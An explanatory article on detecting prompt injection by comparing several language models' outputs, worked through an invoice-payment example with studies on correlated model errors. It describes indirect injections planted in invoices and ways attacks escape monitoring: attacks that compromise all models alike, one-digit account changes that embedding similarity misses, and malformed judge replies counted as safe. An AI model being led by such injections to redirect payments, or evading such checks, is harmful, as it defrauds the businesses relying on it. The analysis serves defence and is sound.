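# Prompt injections and other attacks that escape output comparison between language models

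## How comparing several models' outputs is meant to expose an attack

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece (a token) at a time. Companies use these models to read email, summarise contracts and operate other software, so the models process a lot of text from strangers, some of whom plant commands in it. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Developers have found ways to make such attacks harder, but no way to rule them out.

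One proposed defence is to give the same input to several models, called the *panel*, and compare their outputs. A *divergence check* raises an alarm when the outputs differ by more than a set threshold. The reasoning is that an attack that works on one model will often fail on another, so a successful attack shows up as a disagreement. The idea is older than language models. N-variant systems run differently built versions of one program on the same input and check whether they behave differently.

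A company might use three models, each from a different vendor, to help pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives, each model reads it and proposes a payee, bank account, amount and date for the payment. The system sends the money if the three proposals match and otherwise holds the payment for a clerk to review.

### What a model receives

Each of the three models gets four kinds of text. The *system prompt* holds the developer's standing instructions, here the company's payment rules. The user request is the clerk's instruction to prepare a payment. Retrieved text is what the system fetches for the job, here the invoice and perhaps the purchase order. Tool results are what other software returns when the model calls it, such as the supplier's record with the bank account on file.

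A language model receives text from different sources as one sequence of tokens. The surrounding software adds role tags to label each stretch as system, user or tool text. Training then teaches the model that system text takes priority over user text, and that it may use tool text to inform its answer but should never follow instructions found there.

Role tags have only a weak effect on which speaker a model attributes text to. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a given token. Since the wording never changed, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' text as tool output. Despite the new tags, the classifier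 assigned an average probability of 76 to 88% to "user" and no more than 20% to "tool" across four models, because the models were inferring the speaker from how the text sounded.

The effect also showed up in behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak a file, the researchers kept the malicious command fixed and varied only the wording around it. The agent complied 2% of the time when the command registered as least user-like and 70% when it registered as most user-like. The four models they probed have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal measurements do not cover the largest commercial systems.

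Prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fixed that flaw by setting the command in advance, so that the database can never treat the typed text as part of it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, compares the two flaws because applications built on language models also lack separate channels for data and instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He points out that a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions for a fix to enforce, and he concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

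According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters and role labels are good practice but "do not create a hard security boundary". In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) find that published defences reduce the risk without removing it. They warn that the size of the reduction is hard to compare across studies, which use different agents, attacks and criteria of success.

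A defender who cannot block every injection can look for the effects in models' outputs, and there is some reason to expect those effects to differ between models. Ye and colleagues argue that models which resist an injection do so mainly by recognising attack patterns from training. If they are right, models from vendors who train on different material will have different gaps, and one model may recognise an injection that another misses. But they also found the underlying confusion in every model they probed, which is a reason for caution.

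### Direct and indirect injection, and how to count successes

NIST sorts injections by who carries them out. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the system's own user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who alters something the system will read, such as a document, a web page or a tool result. The user is often the victim, as in David C's example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

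The invoice system faces indirect prompt injection. The clerk is honest, and the attacker is the supplier or somebody who tampered with the supplier's file. One document can reach the whole panel because every model has to read it.

The usual measure of danger is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a January 2025 experiment on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the same model and the same five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one try at each task to 80% with 25 tries at each.

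The arithmetic behind this is simple. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

so that a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance over 392 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take the number 392 from a real case. An earlier study had reported 89% success for its own method of breaking a model's safeguards and 31% for a rival method, but its own method got the best of 392 responses per request and the rival got a single response. The two percentages measure different things, and the gap between them says little about which method is better.

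For the invoice system, a sensible definition of an attempt is one invoice read once by all three models. The attempt succeeds only if money goes to the attacker and the system raises no alarm. A vendor's attack success rate for its own model, however carefully obtained, does not measure how often such attempts succeed.

CAISI summarises a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Participants found at least one working attack against every model, so trusting even the best model on its own with payments is a poor plan.

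### A divergence check, step by step

*Ensemble Model Divergence Analysis for Adversarial Prompt Detection in Generative AI Systems* (2026) describes a check that treats divergence among several models' outputs as a sign of attack. An anonymous author posted it on 29 June to Technical Disclosure Commons, a site where inventors make ideas public. In the research paper *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also treat variation among answers as a sign of attack.

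The operator first chooses models that differ in architecture, size, generation and safety tuning. The operator may also add small "canary" models, presumably because an attack compromises a weak model early, which gives warning. Each model then writes its own response to the user's prompt.

Two models almost never word an answer identically, so a comparison of the raw text would sound the alarm all day. The design instead *embeds* each response: another model converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two responses with vectors **a** and **b**, one usable measure is the cosine distance,

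*d* = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as they turn apart. The system computes it for every pair. A panel of *n* models has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three models give three distances.

The system then combines the distances into one divergence score, for example by averaging them. Suppose the responses of models A and B are 0.05 apart, and model C's response is 0.60 from each of them. The average is about 0.42, so the system flags the prompt if the operator has set the threshold at 0.25.

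The design also lets the operator check each model individually. C's average distance from its neighbours is 0.60, against roughly 0.33 for A and for B, so C is the outlier. This doesn't show which models are right, because C may have fallen for an attack or may be the only one that didn't.

Averaging the pairwise distances makes a single differing output harder to detect as the panel grows. The model that produced it appears in two thirds of the pairs in a panel of three but in only a fifth of the pairs in a panel of ten, so it raises the average less. A large panel needs a lower threshold, or a different aggregate such as the largest single distance.

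The scheme is attractive because nobody has to train it on particular categories of harm. It responds to any disagreement between the models' outputs, so it could in principle catch an injection that no defender has seen before. But the design has been disclosed without published test results, so there are no figures for how many attacks it catches or how often a harmless prompt triggers it.

Two of its features would need to change before it could protect invoice processing. First, the comparison may run alongside the main model to save time, so the score can arrive after the answer has gone out. That is tolerable in a chatbot, because the operator can still act against the account afterwards, but a payment has to wait for the score. Second, the design can combine repeated alarms into a profile of the person writing the prompts. This suits direct injection, where that person is the attacker.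 When the attack is in an invoice, the person writing the prompts is the clerk, so the profile should be of the supplier instead.

### How a majority vote differs

A divergence check compares several models' answers and reports any disagreement. It differs from a *majority vote*, which also uses several models but accepts the answer most of them give, and so can accept an answer even when some models disagree.

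Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a voting system in *HeteroGuard*. One target model answers a question. Three small judge models then read the question and answer, and each replies 1 for harmful or 0 for safe. The system flags the answer if at least two reply 1. The judges come from a pool of six models from different families, and the team tested all 20 possible trios on the answers of five target models to 5,000 prompts. A much larger model supplied the reference labels.

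The number of votes was more informative than the verdict alone. The share of answers that were actually harmful rose with each additional vote, and the increase from one vote to two mattered most. Chen and colleagues suggest a different response for each number of votes, which can be compared with how a divergence check would respond to the same three votes.

| Judges voting "harmful" | Majority vote | Handling that Chen and colleagues suggest | Divergence check on the same votes |
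|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accepts the answer | treat as low risk | silent |
| 1 | accepts the answer | log or monitor | alarm |
| 2 | flags the answer | send to stronger review | alarm |
| 3 | flags the answer | strictest intervention | silent |

A divergence check stops an answer when the judges disagree. If one of three judges votes "harmful", the check stops the answer even though the majority overrules that vote. But it would miss a unanimous "harmful" vote, which is the clearest warning the judges can give.

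Chen and colleagues compared the mixed trios with three copies of one Llama model and found that using different judges sometimes helped. On answers from GLM-4-9B-Chat, 52.5% of the typical mixed trio's flags were correct, compared with 43.6% for the copies, and it wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless answers, compared with 5.4%. On answers from Qwen3-14B, the mixed trio did worse, with 23.1% of its flags correct, compared with 32.8%, and 10.8% of harmless answers flagged, compared with 4.8%. In one case where variety helped, a target model wrote a story that dwelt on a boy's humiliation, which the reference model labelled harmful. All three Llama copies passed it, a small *common-mode failure*, meaning that several components fail in the same way on the same input. In a mixed trio, the Llama judge passed it again, but the other two judges outvoted it.

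The typical mixed trio of models caught only 22% to 68% of the harmful answers, depending on the target model. Chen and colleagues therefore present HeteroGuard as triage, which sorts answers by risk so that stronger reviewers know where to look, and they state that it is not a complete guardrail.

When a judge's reply is malformed, the software counts it as a vote for "safe", which keeps false alarms down in a laboratory. This matters to anyone adapting the system for payments, because an attacker could get a "safe" vote by garbling a judge's reply, without having to persuade the judge.

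### An attack that fools one model

Now suppose a supplier's invoice for €4,200 contains text that the clerk will not notice but the models will read, meant to redirect the payment. Models A and B propose the account on file, but Model C proposes the attacker's. The check compares the four payment fields directly, because two sentences that differ only in an account number may have nearly the same embedding. It finds the mismatch and holds the payment, and the clerk opens the file.

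A majority vote would have selected the right account, two to one, but it would also have discarded the only evidence that somebody had tampered with the invoice. If next month's version of the attack works on B as well as C, the vote will select the attacker's account, while the divergence check will still detect that A's output differs. Because the check is this sensitive, it also raises false alarms. C might equally have misread a smudged digit, so the clerk should treat an alarm as a reason to examine the invoice, not as proof of an attack.

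Attacks as narrow as this one exist. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the hijacking competition, retested 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and found that those that broke weaker models barely worked on stronger ones. It has released 95 attacks that succeeded against one open model, Qwen-3-VL-235B, but transferred to none of the closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A panel of that Qwen model and two of the closed models would probably have disagreed on most of these attacks, if the attack changed something the check compares. The 95 are a favourable sample, however, because Gray Swan judged them safe to publish on the grounds that they did not transfer. Attacks that broke the most resistant model in the competition worked on the others far more often.

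## Working out when the comparison stays silent

In the invoice example, the attack compromised one of the three models, and the mismatch stopped the payment. An attack on a panel can end in three other ways, and in two of them the outputs match.

| Models compromised | Their outputs | Divergence check | The payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | match | silent | goes to the supplier |
| Some | differ | alarm | waits for the clerk |
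| All | differ | alarm | waits for the clerk |
| All | match | silent | goes to the attacker |

The last row is a *silent compromise*, an attack that succeeds while the panel's outputs agree closely enough to raise no alarm. A company can't count on the third row instead. An injection that only derails the models may push them towards three different payments. But a thief wants the money in one particular account, and an injection that names that account gives all three models the same wrong answer to copy.

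### Why the outputs cannot settle the question

Suppose a supplier changes banks and prints the new account number on its next invoice. All three models propose paying that account, and the company should pay. Now suppose instead that the account belongs to a thief, who has tampered with the invoice and planted text that gets all three models to use it. The three proposals are the same in both cases.

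A rule that uses only the outputs can't distinguish the attack from the honest invoice, because the outputs are identical in both cases. If it stays silent, the thief gets the money, and if it raises an alarm, it also holds up the honest invoice. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the odds of an alarm are the same in both cases. A finer measure of distance doesn't help either, because the distance between the proposals is zero in both. The company could hold every payment to a new account, which would stop this thief but also block payments to every honest supplier that changes banks.

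Telling a compromise that the comparison misses from no compromise at all requires information from outside the outputs, such as what the supplier says when someone phones to check. A designer who has only the outputs can still try to make missed compromises rare, or to rule them out for particular kinds of attack.

### How N-variant systems rule out some attacks

The simplest design in *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) has two variants of one program and a monitor that watches both. The variants compute the same results but keep their data in different parts of memory. Every address begins with the bit 0 in the first variant and 1 in the second.

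Many attacks on ordinary software make a program read or write at a fixed address that the attacker has to supply. An address that begins with 0 may compromise the first variant, but it is invalid in the second and causes a memory fault there. An address that begins with 1 causes the fault in the first variant instead. Either way, the monitor detects the fault and stops the system before any output leaves it, so no address works even if the attacker knows the whole design.

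Formally, any input that compromises one variant from a normal state must also put some other variant into a state that triggers the monitor's alarm. The designers meet this requirement by giving the variants what they call disjoint exploitation sets. Among attacks that use fixed addresses, no input belongs to both *E*₁, the set of inputs that compromise the first variant, and *E*₂, the set that compromise the second.

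This guarantee covers only that class of attacks. An attack can work the same way in both variants if it uses relative addresses (distances from the program's current location) or overwrites all of an address except the first bit. Cox and colleagues describe a second variation that catches injected code by marking each machine instruction with a tag specific to its variant. For each class of attack, somebody has to work out why no single input can succeed against every variant.

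The same reasoning applies to a panel of models A, B and C. An attack compromises the panel silently only if its input lies in *E*_A, *E*_B and *E*_C and draws matching outputs from all three models. Guaranteeing that a divergence check catches a class of attacks requires showing that no attack in that class lies in all three sets, and that compromising only one or two of the models always shows up in the comparison.

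The variants in an N-variant system behave identically on ordinary input, so the monitor can stop the system whenever they differ. Language models differ even on ordinary input, so a panel's threshold has to tolerate some disagreement, and an attacker can avoid detection by staying below it.

A panel has more in common with three earlier projects that Cox and colleagues discuss, which compared existing servers, such as Apache on Linux and Microsoft's IIS on Windows. One compared only status codes, so the servers could send out different pages without causing an alarm. Another measured how far the servers' sequences of system calls diverged and set a threshold. Cox and colleagues object that such a system is secure only if the products happen to differ enough to diverge noticeably under attack. They concede, however, that independently designed programs may expose attacks on an application's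 meaning, which rearranging memory does not affect. Prompt injection is such an attack, so the looser design may be the only one available.

### Why different vendors give no such assurance

Vendors all train their models on overlapping text to follow instructions written in ordinary language, and no vendor builds its model to resist the attacks that work on a competitor's. All four models that Ye and colleagues probed showed the same confusion about who is speaking. A buyer can't directly check how much two models' weaknesses overlap, because nobody has a list of the inputs that compromise a given model.

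*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) makes a similar objection to borrowing from Byzantine fault tolerance, a set of methods that keep computers in agreement when some of them malfunction or send false information. These methods let a group of 3*f* + 1 machines tolerate *f* faulty ones, assuming that machines fail independently. The paper calls that assumption unsafe when the machines are language models reviewing proposed changes to a cloud system, because shared training data, architectures and prompts can make several reviewers misjudge the same change. Its system estimates the correlation between each pair of reviewers from past errors. If two reviewers come from the same model family and there is no better evidence, the system assumes a high correlation, possibly high enough that the second reviewer adds nothing.

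In tests on 500 scenarios, a panel of different models approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, while a single reviewer approved 18.5%. The variety of models can't explain all of this improvement, because the panel also gave its reviewers different specialist roles, weighted their votes by past reliability and let some of them veto a change.

A research tradition called *mimic defence* tries to get round the problem by changing the panel over time. *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) breaks its standard architecture, *dynamic heterogeneous redundancy*, into five parts. A pool holds many programs that do the same job in different ways. A scheduler picks several of them to form the online set and keeps replacing them, so the attacker's target keeps changing. An input agent copies each request to every program in that set, and an arbiter compares their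 outputs and votes.

Rotation does not remove a common-mode failure. If every program in the pool has the same flaw, so does every line-up the scheduler can choose. Fu and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which each line-up has few shared flaws but the same few persist from one line-up to the next, and they designed a scheduler to avoid it. They measure the similarity of two programs as the probability that both give a wrong output on a random input,

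similarity = *P*(*V*₁ ∩ *V*₂)

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the sets of inputs that each program gets wrong. Heterogeneity is 1 minus this.

This is the right quantity for predicting random failures, but it is easily misread as a measure of variety. Two identical copies of a program that errs on 1% of inputs always fail together, yet their heterogeneity is 99% because they seldom fail. The estimate also treats known inputs as a random sample of all inputs, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one on which both programs fail.

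### A worked example

Suppose attackers send the company many malicious invoices, and each of the three models is compromised by 10% of them. If the compromises are independent, an invoice compromises all three models with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 and at least one with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Out of 1,000 malicious invoices, 271 on average compromise at least one model, and the check catches 270 of those, or 99.6%.

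Now let 3 of each model's 10 percentage points come from a shared cause, perhaps a style of deception that none of the vendors trained against. The cause is present in 3% of the invoices, and those compromise all three models. On the rest, each model falls independently with probability *q*, where

0.03 + 0.97*q* = 0.10

so *q* is about 0.072. The probabilities become

all three: 0.03 + 0.97*q*³ ≈ 0.030

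at least one: 0.03 + 0.97[1 − (1 − *q*)³] ≈ 0.225

The check now catches about 195 of 225 compromises, or 86.5%. Silent compromises have risen from 1 to 30 per 1,000 invoices, but testing each model separately would still show a 10% compromise rate.

| Points out of 10 that come from the shared cause | All three compromised | At least one compromised | Share of compromises caught |
|---|---|---|---|
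| 0 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 22.5% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 19.2% | 73.9% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Adding models barely reduces silent compromise. With five models and the same shared cause, 3.0% of the invoices still compromise all five. The share of compromises caught rises to 91%, but only because a larger panel has more models that can be compromised individually and set off the alarm. An operator comparing two panels should therefore look at the rate of silent compromise per attempt and treat the share caught with suspicion.

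With the shared cause, the divergence check is also only about one and a half times better than a majority vote, down from 28 times better under independence. The vote selects the attacker's account when at least two of the three models propose it, which happens for 2.8% of invoices under independence and 4.4% with the shared cause.

The example's assumptions bias its results in different directions. It assumes that models give matching outputs whenever an attack compromises all of them, which overstates silent compromises if some attacks make the models' outputs differ. It also assumes that the comparison detects every partial compromise, which overstates what the check catches. An early prototype by Cox and colleagues, for instance, checked only the replies that servers sent over the network, so an attacker could corrupt stored data in one variant without being detected. Finally, the example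 assumes that the shared cause affects all three models or none, though in practice two models may share a weakness that the third lacks.

The 10% and the 3 points are invented figures for a fixed stream of attacks. An attacker who discovers the shared cause will send only invoices that use it, which will raise the rate of silent compromise per attempt far above 3%.

### How often independently built systems err together

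Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in *N-version programming*, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 versions of one program failed independently. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded-systems engineers, reports that they ran each version through a million tests and rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

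Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe the individual programs as extremely reliable, yet more than one failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. They conclude that minor differences in the teams' working environment would probably not have reduced the shared failures much. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that critics had misdescribed their work, which examined one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The same hypothesis matters for the worked example above.

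Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. A payment system has an easier target, but a tester still needs about 3,000 representative attempts without a silent compromise to be 95% confident that such compromises occur in fewer than 0.1% of attempts.

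Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, took up Knight and Leveson's question of whether separately written programs fail independently, using programs written by twelve language models. They used 224 problems, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests would share one failed test on average. Programs from different models shared far more failures than chance would produce, but fewer than programs from the same model.

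Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes and found that five programs together solved 91% of the problems, against 88% for a single program. Voting achieved only 0.43 of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently with three programs and 0.44 with five, and less than 0.3 when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt, so asking one model the same question in several ways is a weak substitute for asking different models.

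### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

A divergence check fails when models are wrong in the same way, so it helps to know how often that happens by accident. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, from Stanford's Helm project, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

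| Set of answers | Wrong answers that matched | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy and other features, the wrong answers of two models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even across companies and architectures. A buyer who picks the strongest model from each of three vendors will therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will match.

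Two models can also be more alike than their brand names suggest. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

They also looked at agreement across a whole group, using models that rated CVs against job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have missed every interview, but around 20% did. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% isn't purely a measure of error. But it does show that multiplying the individual rejection rates greatly underestimates how often every employer rejects the same applicant.

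Raw agreement is a misleading guide to dependence, because good models agree mostly by being right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

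where *c*_obs is the agreement they observe and *c*_exp is the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. If the two models in fact agree on 91% of the questions, *κ* is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than independence would give, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. With this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

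*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) extends these findings to newer models, comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). The rate expected by chance was 31%, even after allowing for each model's tendency to favour certain letters. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the observed rate was 71%, against 38% expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 6 of the 12 questions both got wrong (50%, against 27% expected by chance), but 12 questions are too few to be conclusive.

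All four models were wrong on 6 of the 46 questions. This was a small, exploratory comparison, and Ding suspects that some questions have faulty answer keys, which would make correct answers look like shared errors. A larger part of the same study shows that comparing copies of one model is no safer. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question in at least 80% of 50 tries, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

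An operator might choose models whose answers differ, hoping they will fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this on 38 models. They compared the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts in two ways, then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

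The first comparison measured difference in meaning using embeddings, as the divergence check in the previous section does. This difference barely predicted excess shared error, which averaged 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart, on a scale where 0 is chance. The second comparison used file compression. Two texts that share many patterns take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. After correcting for how often each character occurs, Tieman and Markou found that excess shared error fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar.

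Choosing models this way might therefore halve the excess, but it wouldn't remove it. The scale also leaves out part of the problem, because Tieman and Markou estimated chance from how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other models. That is sensible for finding what is special about a pair, but a divergence check raises no alert whenever the models agree on a wrong answer, including one that attracts every model.

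In all these studies, the models' wrong answers matched only when the models made the same mistake on their own. An injection can supply the mistake, so once it has compromised every model, their outputs probably match more often than the wrong answers did in these tests.

### Counting how many independent checks a panel is worth

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measures shared failure in a setting closer to the invoice system. An agent proposes an action, such as deleting a database, and several checks inspect it before it runs. One check is a rule layer of 174 text patterns, with no language model in it. GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) act as judges and provide the other checks. Yang ran all the checks on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

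Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. To express such results on one scale, Yang asks how many independent layers would let through as much as the real ones did:

*n*_mult = ln *P*_joint / ln *g*

Here *P*_joint is the share of dangerous actions that every layer missed, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The formula comes from solving *g*ⁿ = *P*_joint for *n*. For Haiku and Opus it gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, which means the two judges together provide about as much protection as 1.3 independent ones.

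Two layers that miss exactly the same actions score 1, provided their miss rates are equal. If the rates differ, the lowest possible score is higher, because the better layer limits the joint misses. With miss rates of 5% and 20%, *g* is 10%, and complete overlap gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.10, or 1.3. A score of 1.3 can therefore mean some independence or none, and Yang reports this floor beside every result:

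| Layers | Score if independent | Floor | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 2 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| The three Claude judges | 3 | 1.13 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 4 | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 2 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

In these scores, a judge's decision to refer an action to a human counts as a miss. If it is counted as a catch instead, the range widens to 1.21–1.57 for two judges and to 1.80–2.13 for the rule layer with a judge.

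Pairing judges from different vendors helped little. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored 1.34 to 1.44, against 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models, but the GPT-5.5 answers came from an older collection that lacked the model's exact version. Yang then added a DeepSeek judge, with full records, on two of the three sets of actions. Its pairings with the other four judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, so the apparent advantage of a second vendor disappeared.

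Yang's counts also show how well a divergence check would have worked if it compared only whether each judge stopped the action. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 dangerous actions, including 29 that both missed. At least one of them was wrong on 89 actions, and they disagreed on 60 of those, so the check would have caught 67% of the cases in which either judge erred. If their misses had been independent, it would have caught about 94%. All three Claude judges missed 26 of the 560 actions (4.6%), compared with about one expected if their misses were independent. This is a higher rate of silent failure than the invented shared cause produced in the invoice example.

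These overlaps don't prove that the judges share a flaw. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately built programs fail together. Suppose no judge misses any of the easy half of cases and each misses 20% of the hard half, or 10% overall. Even if the judges err independently on each hard case, two of them will both miss 2% of all cases, twice the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all cases. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap came from difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Whatever the cause, the check doesn't alert the operator when the judges miss the same case.

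The rule layer did better because it works differently from a judge, but its score does not measure how much it catches. On one set of actions, from areas its rules were not written for, it missed 53% of the dangerous ones. On a collection from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang states that the study did not establish independence. Its results make a rule layer a candidate to add to a panel in areas where someone can write good rules.

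Testing checks one at a time would not have revealed any of this. When Yang added a set of cloud-computing rules to the rule layer, the layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Similarly, a panel's operator could upgrade one model and wrongly assume that the panel has improved. A model may also change without the operator's involvement. For 50 of the 112 batches sent to Opus, the vendor's system answered with a different version from the one Yang had requested, and the change was usually visible only in the log of each call.

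None of the studies behind these figures used an *adaptive attacker*, someone who studies the defence and adjusts the attack to beat it. They measure how often systems fail together when nobody is trying to make them. Yang warns operators not to read a score near 2 as protection against someone who looks for inputs that every layer misses. An earlier study that Yang describes did use an adaptive attacker, against seven defences built around a single model. It found positively correlated failures in all fifteen pairs it could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. Because those defences all depended on the same model, the result does not carry over directly to a panel of different models.

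## Choosing what to compare and where to set the alarm

The invoice arithmetic depends on the comparison detecting every attack that compromises only some of the models. It does so only if it checks what the attack changes and a change of that size sets off the alarm. Otherwise an attacker needs to compromise only one model to succeed undetected, provided the system acts on that model's output.

A check can compare five kinds of object, from the words of an answer to the effects of acting on it.

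| What the check compares | What one compromised model can slip past it | Harmless differences it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | harm outside the text | almost any rewording |
| Meaning, by a similarity score | a changed digit or an added "not"; harm outside the text | different emphasis, length or level of detail |
| Fields of a structured answer | a change to a field the check leaves out; harm outside the answer | spacing, date formats, misread characters |
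| Tool calls with their parameters | a change inside a parameter the check ignores or compares loosely | steps in another order, an extra lookup |
| Resulting state of the system | data sent elsewhere; effects that come later | timestamps, automatically generated reference numbers |

Exact wording is useful only where an answer has one correct form, such as "yes" or an account number.

### Small changes that decide the outcome

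Suppose models A and B each write "Pay €4,200 to account 10482736", and an injection makes model C write "Pay €4,200 to account 10482786", which differs by one digit. If C's sentence has an embedding distance of 0.01 (an invented figure) from each of the others, the average over the three pairs is about 0.007. This is far below the threshold of 0.25 used earlier, so the check raises no alarm. If C's proposal is sent to the bank, the thief gets the money even though two of the three models were right.

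A check that compares the account fields character by character holds the payment if they differ at all, as 10482736 and 10482786 do. A real thief's account number would usually differ from the supplier's in several digits, which may move the embedding a little further, but the rest of the sentence would still be the same.

Measurements support the low invented score. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) put each whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder's stake, then compared the embeddings of sentences with consecutive numbers. The similarities clustered close to 1, so the cosine distances were close to 0. Consecutive numbers were easier to tell apart without the sentence, so the surrounding words were masking the difference between the numbers.

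They also gave 13 embedding models 1,000 questions of the form "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The right answer's embedding was closer to the question's than the wrong answer's was 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. For four-digit whole numbers, the average was exactly 50%. Accuracy fell as numbers gained significant figures, so embeddings are poorly suited to comparing account numbers.

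Embedding similarity can also miss negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One widely used model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Of the nine models in the example, eight scored the negation as closer to the headline than the paraphrase, and one scored them equally.

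Converted to distances, those two scores are 0.18 for the harmless rewording and 0.06 for the reversal of meaning. A threshold between them flags the rewording and passes the reversal, a lower one flags both, and a higher one passes both. The headline is a single example, and embeddings did better on a larger collection. Among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. In the other 23%, the negation was at least as close as the paraphrase, so no threshold could flag the negation without also flagging the paraphrase.

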